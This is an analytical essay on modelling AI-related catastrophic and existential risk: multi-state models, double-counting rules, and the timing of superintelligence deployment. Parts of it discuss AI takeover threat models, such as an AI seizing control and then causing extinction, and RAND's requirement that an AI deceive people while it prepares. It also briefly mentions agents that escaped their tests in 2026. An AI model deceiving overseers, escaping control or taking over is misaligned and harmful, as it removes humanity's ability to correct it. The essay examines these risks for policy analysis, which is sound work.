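The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, argues that AI is weakening the boundaries between dangers that governments used to manage separately. A cyberattack on a power grid might cut off the data that military AI systems rely on. The victim, unsure who was responsible or what would come next, might respond with force. False reports of an attack, spread by AI at the same time, could push leaders to escalate if the reports matched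 their existing fears.

These sequences are plausible, but the report gives no probabilities for them. Failures that happen together also do not always cause one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) distinguishes failures that share a weakness from failures that spread. If two power grids fail because both run the same faulty AI software, the remedy is to use different software. Engineers need a way to disconnect the grids if one brings down the other.

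Knock-on effects may add little to the yearly hazards. Suppose the biological hazard is 0.2% a year and a biological catastrophe has a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, perhaps because a government mistakes the epidemic for an enemy attack. This adds 0.01 percentage points to the nuclear hazard. The doubled chance of war considered above added twenty times as much. But the second catastrophe matters more than its low probability implies, because it would strike a world that the first had already weakened.

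### Intact, damaged and terminal worlds

A model that stops at the first catastrophe cannot represent a weakened world. Statisticians handle this with a multi-state model, in which a patient can fall ill, recover or die. A model of catastrophes needs at least three states. An intact world has suffered no great catastrophe or has recovered from one. A damaged world has lost much of its population or industry but could still recover. A terminal world has reached extinction or some other loss from which it cannot recover.

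Let I and D be the probabilities that the world is intact and damaged at a given time. An intact world becomes damaged at a yearly rate a and terminal at a rate b. A damaged world recovers at a rate r and becomes terminal at a rate d. The probabilities then change as follows:

dI/dt = rD − (a + b)I

dD/dt = aI − (r + d)D

The probability of a terminal world is whatever remains, 1 − I − D.

Suppose that each year an intact world has a 0.4% chance of being damaged (a) and a 0.1% chance of ending directly (b), while a damaged world has a 4% chance of recovering (r) and a 1% chance of ending (d). One in five damaged worlds then ends without recovering, and an intact world has a 14.4% chance of reaching the terminal state within 100 years. A single-event model would give 9.5% if it counted only direct terminal catastrophes, and 39.3% if it treated every catastrophe as final.

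The multi-state model also includes effects of AI that come after the first catastrophe:

| Change to the example | Chance of a terminal world within 100 years |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Damaging catastrophes are half as frequent | 12.1% |
| Recovery is twice as fast | 12.6% |
| The yearly danger to a damaged world doubles | 18.4% |

Faster recovery helps nearly as much here as preventing half the damaging catastrophes. If AI helped survivors restore farming and electricity, a single-event model would leave out that benefit. It would also leave out the harm if AI left behind dangers that only a functioning government could contain.

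The hazards can also differ between states. A damaged world might be more exposed to pathogens but face almost no danger from new AI if it had no chip factories.

The danger of the damaged state is uncertain. Hanson (2007) argues in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* that large disruptions can reduce a society's output by far more than the direct damage, because modern economies depend on carefully matched kinds of capital and on people's willingness to coordinate. If so, the death toll alone would understate how weak the survivors were.

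Recovery may also be incomplete. The forum post *Population After a Catastrophe* argues that world population would probably not return to its present level, because many survivors would still want small families, and that a smaller population would be less resilient. If so, the model needs a fourth state for worlds that have rebuilt their industry but are easier to destroy than before the catastrophe.

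Each extra state adds rates to estimate. Nobody has observed a modern global civilisation recovering from collapse, so estimates of r and d rest on judgement. The model is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for forecasting.

Sienicki and Sienicki use a simpler version without yearly rates:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

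They give no numbers, but they show how the second factor can mislead. Suppose 10 of 100 worlds suffer a catastrophe, and eight of those recover. A new policy prevents five of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the two permanent ones, leaving four catastrophes and three recoveries. The share that recovers falls from 80% to 75%, which makes the policy look harmful to recovery, even though it halves the number of worlds permanently lost from two to one.

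### Damage that builds up slowly

An AI catastrophe may build up from many smaller harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this "accumulative" picture with the usual "decisive" one, in which a superintelligent system suddenly destroys or overpowers humanity. In the accumulative picture, AI causes harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs, which gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until a shock that society would once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

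In this picture, AI changes how often shocks lead to collapse, even if shocks stay as common as before. Suppose a serious shock has a 10% chance of happening each year and 1% of such shocks lead to collapse, so the hazard of collapse is 0.1% a year. If decades of erosion raise the share that lead to collapse from 1% to 5%, the hazard rises to 0.5% a year, and anyone who counted only shocks would miss the increase.

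The argument is more convincing as a criticism of models that treat AI's everyday harms as irrelevant to extinction than as a prediction. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and without them it's hard to tell a society approaching collapse from one with ordinary troubles. Institutions also repair themselves, and AI may help them do it. Researchers could look for erosion before a collapse by measuring how long societies take to recover from similar shocks, such as large power cuts.

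"Gradual disempowerment" is a related idea that needs no final shock. The Federation of American Scientists describes people handing over control piece by piece to AI systems they understand less and less. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could lose all influence over the future in this way while remaining alive and even prosperous. In a multi-state model, that world would pass from intact to terminal without looking damaged. Handing tasks to AI does not by itself lead to this outcome, so someone who predicts it also has to explain why people could never take control back.

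### AI acting through other hazards' weapons

According to the Federation of American Scientists, an AI system with the goal of harming people could hack computers, obtain money, manipulate people and speed up work on existing kinds of weapon. The Federation adds that current systems do not yet appear to have all the abilities this would take.

In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND examined whether AI could kill everyone by such means. As Vermeer explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American, they tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI's attempt to cause human extinction could succeed, not whether an AI would make one.

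| Route | RAND's finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too widely scattered |
| Pathogens | Possible, but likelihood unknown | Isolated communities would survive the first wave |
| Deliberate global heating with gases far stronger than carbon dioxide | A true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear | Someone would have to make the gases on an industrial scale without detection |

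Vermeer expects that even if all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads were launched, some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter, and they might rebuild the population. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species.

The team concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while it prepared, and the ability to keep operating after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer regards extinction by AI as very hard to bring about but not impossible, and accepts that somebody might create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

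Studying each route separately probably makes extinction look harder to cause than it is. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's warning that a capable attacker might combine several methods. A pathogen that killed 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million. A second attack that killed 99% of those would leave 800,000, as many as a single pathogen that killed 99.99%. People on remote islands might well escape both, so a second attack would usually kill a smaller share unless the attacker aimed it at the survivors. The RAND report considers such a case, in which nuclear weapons are launched at places where people are still alive. It also warns that a collapsed society would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

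The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND asked the wrong question in its study. It points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, with about nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of them, or roughly 0.01%. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. The Observatory also sees no reason why a superintelligent system would limit itself to the three routes RAND chose.

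One reader defended the study in the comments, saying that RAND had deliberately limited its question to methods of extinction and that critics should describe a method that would work. The Observatory replied, citing past genocides, that methods are easy to find once a ruler controls a population.

The Observatory is right that AI could cause extinction without killing everyone quickly. Its objection also weakens RAND's fourth requirement, because an AI in control could keep human workers until it had machines to replace them. The Dutch example is less persuasive. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb more cities, and the post does not explain how an AI would get that kind of force. RAND's finding therefore offers some reassurance about sudden extinction, but much less about permanent loss of control.

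Both sides' arguments support reducing the dangers that AI could exploit. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and monitoring more closely for pandemics. These measures would help against attacks by either people or AI.

### Counting a pandemic started by an AI

A pandemic started by an AI system could count as a biological catastrophe or an AI catastrophe, but it must not count as both. One rule classifies events by the weapon, and another by who or what decided to use it. The table gives invented yearly hazards for a world with advanced AI.

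| Who or what decided | With a pathogen | With nuclear weapons | By other means | Total by decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI's help | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0 | 0.40% |
| People with AI's help | 0.10% | 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
| An AI system | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.25% |
| Total by weapon | 0.30% | 0.35% | 0.10% | 0.75% |

Classifying catastrophes by weapon gives a biological hazard of 0.30%, a nuclear hazard of 0.35% and an AI hazard of 0.10%. Counting every catastrophe that results from an AI system's decision as an AI catastrophe changes these figures to 0.20%, 0.30% and 0.25%. The AI hazard rises from a third of the biological hazard to 1.25 times it solely because the classification changed.

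Both rules give the correct total risk. Suppose the hazards without AI are those in the first row, 0.10% for biological catastrophe and 0.30% for nuclear war. Under the weapon rule, AI triples the biological hazard, raises the nuclear hazard by a sixth and adds an AI catastrophe hazard of 0.10%. Under the decider rule, it doubles the biological hazard, does not change the nuclear hazard and adds an AI catastrophe hazard of 0.25%. The total rises by 0.35 percentage points under either rule.

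People get the total wrong when they mix the rules. If biologists count every engineered pandemic, nuclear experts count every nuclear war and AI researchers count everything an AI system decides, their figures add up to 0.90%, because the pandemics and nuclear wars that AI started appear twice. If every group instead assumes that another is counting those events, the figures add up to only 0.60%.

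People who publish estimates seldom say which rule they follow. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that people in the industry use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and that some mean only extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. The word "causes" is also ambiguous, since it might cover a terrorist who used a chatbot. Adding a p(doom) to a forecast of engineered pandemics makes sense only if we know what each of them includes.

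Classifying catastrophes by weapon is better for planning defences, because a vaccine works no matter who released the virus. A defence that halved every figure in the pathogen column would remove 0.15 points, including 0.05 from pandemics started by AI. The gain might be smaller, because an AI system that could not use a pathogen might try something else. Classifying catastrophes by decider is better for prevention, since police can watch a terrorist group, whereas preventing an attack by an AI system requires safer training and closer monitoring.

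It is often harder to identify who or what made the decision behind a catastrophe than which weapon was used. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish harm caused by an AI's own actions, by people whom AI has made more capable, and by the way people, institutions and AI interact, but they accept that these categories overlap. If a president launches missiles because AI software gave a false alarm, the harm results from both a human decision and a software error.

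The Federation of American Scientists describes a similar problem with a common national security formula, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. An AI agent with broad access and little supervision is a vulnerability for the company that runs it. If the agent begins to pursue its own aims, it also becomes a threat, much like a disloyal employee. The Federation therefore treats the formula as a rough guide and warns against taking it literally.

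Neither rule covers everything AI changes. Suppose one country bombed another's data centres to stop a superintelligence and the conflict turned nuclear. Under both rules, this would count as an ordinary nuclear war, because people made every decision and the weapons were nuclear, even though it would not have happened without AI. Counting it as part of AI's effect would require comparing worlds with and without AI.

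The effects of separate policies do not simply add up. A pandemic that required both a rogue AI and an unguarded supply of synthetic DNA would not happen if a government removed either one. If the government used both AI monitoring and DNA screening and credited each with preventing the pandemic, it would count the same pandemic twice.

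## Whether earlier or later deployment lowers the total risk

Even when each catastrophe counts only once, the total risk depends on when advanced AI arrives. Waiting gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also prolongs the dangers that a trustworthy superintelligence might end. The safest date may therefore be neither the earliest nor the latest possible.

Discussions of this trade-off usually distinguish state risks from transition risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in some condition, such as having nuclear arsenals, while a transition risk occurs once, when the world moves from one condition to another. In this framework, building superintelligence carries a transition risk, but it moves the world out of a condition that already carries state risks.

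### How large a one-off risk would be worth taking

Suppose the background hazard, from everything except the transition to advanced AI, is 0.6% a year, and successful AI would immediately cut it to 0.1%. Without AI, humanity has a 74.1% chance of getting through the next 50 years. With AI, it must first survive the transition, and then it has a 95.1% chance of getting through 50 years at the lower hazard. If q is the transition risk, AI improves the odds when (1 − q) × 95.1% is greater than 74.1%, which means when q is below about 22%.

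In general, if AI cuts the yearly hazard from b to a, the break-even transition risk over H years is

q = 1 − e^(−(b − a)H)

The one-off risk worth accepting to deploy AI depends heavily on how far ahead one looks. The same AI would justify a risk of 4.9% to someone who cares only about the next ten years, but 39% to someone who cares about the next hundred. Over a long enough period, almost any one-off risk would be justified, because a world where the risk of catastrophe stays at 0.6% a year forever will eventually suffer one.

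That comparison is between deploying AI now and never deploying it. Usually, it could also be deployed later, when it is safer.

### How long to wait

Suppose the transition risk is 10% today and safety research reduces it at a steady 10% a year, to 10% × e^(−0.1T) after T years. Each year of waiting is also a year spent at a hazard of 0.6% instead of 0.1%.

| Years of waiting | Transition risk at launch | Chance of surviving 50 years |
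|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 87.1% |
| 7.4 | 4.8% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 84.9% |
| No launch | none | 74.1% |

The best wait is about 7.4 years, but any wait between five and ten years gives almost the same result. Even a 17-year wait is slightly better than deploying immediately.

To find the best date in general, write q(T) for the transition risk after a wait of T years. The chance of surviving the whole period is

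S = e^(−bT) × (1 − q(T)) × e^(−a(H − T))

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to T shows that S rises with further waiting as long as

(yearly fall in q) / (1 − q) > b − a

The left side is the proportional gain in the chance of surviving the transition, and the right side is the background hazard that AI would remove. At the start of the example, the transition risk is falling by one percentage point a year and the chance of surviving the transition is 0.9. The left side is therefore 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1 points, well above the 0.5 points of background hazard. The two sides are equal after 7.4 years. The rule does not depend on H, so people who look 50 and 100 years ahead should choose the same date, even though they would accept very different risks if the only alternative were never deploying AI.

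*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a 2021 model of this kind by Binder, in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. The version here also subtracts the hazard that remains after a successful launch.

The best wait before launch is shorter when safety research is either very slow or very fast. In the example, if research reduced the risk by less than about 4.5% a year, immediate launch would be best because waiting would reduce the risk too little to justify the delay. If research reduced the risk by 50% a year, the best wait would be 4.6 years, because by then the risk would be down to 1%.

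The background hazard of 0.6% is invented and is much higher than most published estimates. The next table applies the rule to the published baselines for biological and nuclear catastrophe. The assumptions are that each source's AI figure is today's transition risk, that safety research reduces this risk by 10% a year, and that successful AI eliminates the biological and nuclear hazards.

| Source and severity | AI risk at the start | Hazard AI would remove, per year | Best wait |
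|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 10% | 0.035% | 34 years |
| Experts, extinction | 3% | 0.020% | 27 years |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.0011% | 36 years |
| Experts, over 10% dead | 12% | 0.15% | 21 years |
| Superforecasters, over 10% dead | 2.13% | 0.063% | 12 years |

These dates are not forecasts, because the AI figures cover many decades and already allow for some safety work. Nobody knows, either, whether research could keep up a 10% yearly improvement for 30 years. Even with slower progress, waiting lowers the risk at first in every row, as long as safety research reduces the AI risk by at least 3% of its value a year. The experts and superforecasters disagree enormously about the size of the risks, but their extinction figures lead to similar waits because the rule depends mainly on how AI's risk compares with the others.

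### Four models that answer different questions

Much of the apparent disagreement among published models of timing comes from differences in what they count and what they delay. McAleese asks when superintelligence should arrive if the aim is to avoid existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents an economic model of speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) considers a one-year pause in science. Bostrom asks what timing would be best for people alive today.

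| Model | What changes | What counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | Arrival of superintelligence | Existential catastrophe | Delay helps unless other new technologies are more dangerous |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Pace of all technology | Long-term survival | Speed lowers state risk, but has an unclear effect on transition risk |
| Clancy | One year of science | Income, health and the value of the future | A pause is worthwhile only if extinction risk and the future's value are high enough |
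| Bostrom | Launch of superintelligence | Length and quality of existing people's lives | Launch fairly soon, often after a short pause |

McAleese guesses that the risk from superintelligence was 50% in 2022 and falls by about one percentage point with each year of safety research. The yearly state risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and similar dangers is about 0.003%, some 300 times smaller than that yearly reduction. If those were the only other dangers, McAleese thinks humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

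The stronger argument for early deployment is the risk from other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts their combined risk this century at about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI, and concludes that the net effect of delay is uncertain. But the timing rule compares yearly changes, not totals. Even if the whole 8% fell within one decade, it would add less than 0.9% a year. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year, the first year of delay raises the chance of a safe transition from 50% to 51%, a relative gain of 2%. McAleese's own numbers therefore favor delay more clearly than McAleese suggests.

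Trammell and Aschenbrenner come closest to a general argument for faster progress. If the danger depends only on the current level of technology, moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. They also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, so faster growth makes the hazard fall sooner. In their simulation, the current hazard is 0.1% a year and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, but a one-off risk of 1.1% from the leap itself would cancel the gain.

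The result changes when the risk comes from developing technology rather than from having it. Doubling the pace of development halves how long the risk lasts, so the total stays the same if the yearly risk doubles. If the yearly risk more than doubles, as it might if developers skip tests, faster progress raises the total unless better policy offsets the increase.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their result applies only when every relevant technology speeds up together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve on their old schedule, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Speeding up AI while vaccine factories and arms-control talks keep their usual pace looks more like that example than like their main model.

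Clancy's pause would delay when small groups could engineer new pandemics, but it would lose a year of progress in income and health. If such pandemics could not end civilisation, the year of science would be worth having as long as the pandemics added less than about 0.13–0.15% to yearly mortality. The tournament forecasts imply smaller increases, about 0.002% for superforecasters and 0.04% for experts.

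Including the risk of extinction changes the result. On the experts' figures, Clancy would favour the pause if the future beyond the present era is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of today's global welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, that future would have to be worth at least about 20,000 such years. Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right. He puts the chance that faster science is not worth its extinction risk at about 6%, but accepts that large enough losses in those cases could still outweigh the gains in the rest.

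Clancy leaves out AI's own dangers, partly because companies drive AI progress outside the academic system that the model describes, so this analysis is not an argument for or against pausing AI. The possibility that AI will soon produce better defences strengthens the case for slowing dangerous biology in the meantime.

### Why Bostrom's dates are so early

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, which is mostly ageing. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. An immediate launch would then increase life expectancy even with a 97% chance of killing everyone, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, launching it would increase life expectancy only if the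 chance of killing everyone were below about 33%.

Replacing the invented hazard of 0.6% with a death rate of 2.5% makes the best wait before deployment much shorter. The table compares the two aims when safety research cuts the transition risk by 10% a year. The middle column uses Bostrom's basic model, and the last column uses the invented example above.

| Transition risk at the start | Best wait for the life expectancy of people now alive | Best wait for avoiding catastrophe |
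|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 7 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 24 years |

Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't show which timing minimises the risk of catastrophe. In a note at the start of the online version, he explains that he had planned to analyse that question too, but left it out to keep the paper from growing even longer. The model gives no weight to people not yet born, so it counts human extinction only as the early deaths of those alive at the time.

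This leads to conclusions few people would accept. Bostrom notes that the risk can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would pass the basic test, because 4% of 1,400 years is more than 40 years. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the acceleration that Bostrom's paper supports abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom answers part of this criticism in advance by presenting the paper as one perspective among several and saying that it does not by itself support any particular policy. A government could reasonably count the deaths from ageing that a delay would allow, but they belong in a separate calculation from the risk of catastrophe.

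### Would successful AI end the other dangers?

Most arguments for early deployment assume that AI would remove the other hazards if it went well. McAleese argues, almost from the definition of superintelligence, that a system far more capable than people and on their side could eliminate any further risk. But an AI able to remove a danger may not be allowed to. An AI that faithfully obeys one government will not disarm that government, and it could disarm the others only with their consent or by force. Trying to disarm them by force might start a nuclear war.

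Vaccines also depend on cooperation, even if AI can design them quickly. If the hazards shrink but don't disappear, it is worth accepting less transition risk, so the best launch date is later. The transition risk here again starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year.

| Background hazard after success (0.6% before) | Break-even transition risk over 50 years | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 7 years |
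| 0.3% | 14% | 12 years |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 23 years |

In the last row, launching today at a 10% risk would be worse than never launching. The remaining hazard must also include later AI systems, since a well-behaved AI may not be able to contain badly behaved ones.

The transition may also happen more than once. Five separate projects that each carried an independent 5% risk would together carry a risk of 22.6%, slightly above the break-even value in the first row. McAleese avoids this problem by assuming that the first aligned superintelligence would probably prevent a later one from doing harm. That might require it to stop every rival project in the world, which would give whoever controls it a great deal of power.

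Supporters of early deployment can reply that AI could reduce these risks without imposing anything. Bostrom suggests that it could advise leaders on the consequences of their decisions, help them coordinate to avoid war and counter new bioweapons. For example, better ways to verify a treaty might let rivals disarm who would not have trusted each other before. This is plausible, but the benefit would depend on governments taking the advice, so it seems safer to assume that AI would partly reduce the risks than that it would eliminate them.

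Another reply, from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, is that if technology stopped advancing while any hazard remained, catastrophe would become certain in the long run. That is true of a permanent stop, but a ten-year delay would add only about 0.35 percentage points to the cumulative hazard, based on Ord's figures for biological and nuclear catastrophe.

### If AI makes the world more dangerous first

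If AI raises the other hazards before it lowers them, as in some of the earlier examples, deployment justifies less transition risk. If the background hazard doubles to 1.2% for five years before falling to 0.1%, the break-even risk over 50 years drops from 22% to about 18%.

Deploying superintelligence earlier can lower the total risk if the dangerous years come before it. Bostrom worries that systems slightly less capable than AGI could spread bioweapons, autonomous drones and political chaos, or raise the stakes between governments enough to cause a major war. If the hazard stayed at 1.2% until superintelligence reduced it to 0.1%, the best wait in the example would fall from 7.4 years to about a month, because each year of delay would add more than twice as much risk as before.

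That is a reason for haste only in a world that already has the dangerous systems. Before they exist, the same facts are a reason to postpone them or prepare for them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people can't leave a problem to an aligned superintelligence if it arises too early, or if the window for solving it closes early. An engineered pandemic made possible by a weaker model would arise too early.

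Defences that don't depend on superintelligence also allow a longer wait. If DNA screening and better masks kept the hazard at 0.6% despite the new systems, the best wait would return to 7.4 years. McAleese similarly recommends slowing all risky technologies while speeding up protective ones, so that delaying AI does not simply leave humanity exposed to other dangers.

### Safety research that needs capable models

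The examples so far assume that waiting makes AI safer at a constant rate. But researchers may learn much more from a nearly finished system than from years of work on its predecessors. Bostrom calls this a safety windfall. He expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months after AGI becomes available, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of tractable problems.

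Suppose a year of research cuts the transition risk by 3% if it is done before the system exists, but by half if it is done in the first year after. A 10% risk would fall to 9.7% in the first case and 5% in the second, so a developer who can wait only one year should wait after building the system. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards AGI and then pause before full deployment, and it holds for avoiding catastrophe as well as for extending lives.

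The plan fails if the pause doesn't happen. A company that has just built what may be the most valuable product in history will face enormous pressure to release it. Bostrom himself notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so the leader could not pause for long without losing its lead.

An unreleased system may also be dangerous, as the agents that escaped from their tests in 2026 showed on a small scale. To avoid this risk, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stopping before anyone trains a dangerous system. It argues that the limit has to be conservative because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. A developer following Bostrom's plan might create a dangerous system before finding a good time to pause.

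An early pause could also add risk if algorithms keep improving during it. The treaty proposal estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After a five-year pause that limited only computing power, building superintelligence might take about 1/240 as much of it. Many more groups could then afford to build it, including some with no safety team. The proposal would therefore restrict algorithm research too, although research is much harder to monitor than data centres.

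In Gan's model, a developer can use growing computing power to lower the risk by first putting all of it into safety research and then following its original development path. If computing power quadruples during a year's delay, the developer can keep to the original pace with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can put much of the rest into safety. In his main scenario, this approach reduces the chance of losing control of AI from 75% at full speed to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough to meet both his limit on monthly danger and his deadline.

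Those figures depend on one group's judgements about AI risk and on a guess about how much protection a month of safety research provides. At the productivity Gan assumes, developers need at least 17 months of all-out safety research to bring the most capable model within his limit. At half that productivity, they would need more than 34 months, but the deadline allows only 30 for the whole project. Gan points out that nobody has measured this productivity. The timing rule depends on it just as much, because it determines how quickly q falls.

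### When rivals don't wait

Gan's deadline allows 12 months of delay, based on an estimate that the nearest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Countries could therefore wait the 20 or 30 years in the earlier table only if they acted together.

For a single developer, waiting can raise the risk if a less careful rival takes the lead. Suppose a careful developer could launch today at a 10% risk or in a year at 9%, while its rival would launch at 20%. Waiting is riskier if the rival has more than about a 9% chance of launching during that year. This assumes that the careful developer's launch would prevent the rival's, because the rival's risk would remain if it launched anyway.

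Governments may also use the wrong background hazard. Suppose safety research cuts the risk from deploying AI by 10% a year. A government that cares only about its own survival, and sees a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed, would deploy AI once that risk fell to about 9%. Someone who wanted to protect humanity, and used Ord's figures, would wait until it fell to about 0.35%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states in this position. Each gains by deploying AGI first, but both suffer if either deploys an unsafe system, and deploying AGI without any safety research almost guarantees failure. The model assumes that more time automatically means more learning. This may not hold in a race, because developers might spend an extra year making their systems more capable instead of safer.

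The race may be easier to avoid than this suggests. Rendall and colleagues observe that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and they urge the United States to work on safety, both alone and with other countries, instead of provoking a race. If they are right, an American decision to hurry, justified by the threat of a careless rival, could create that rival.
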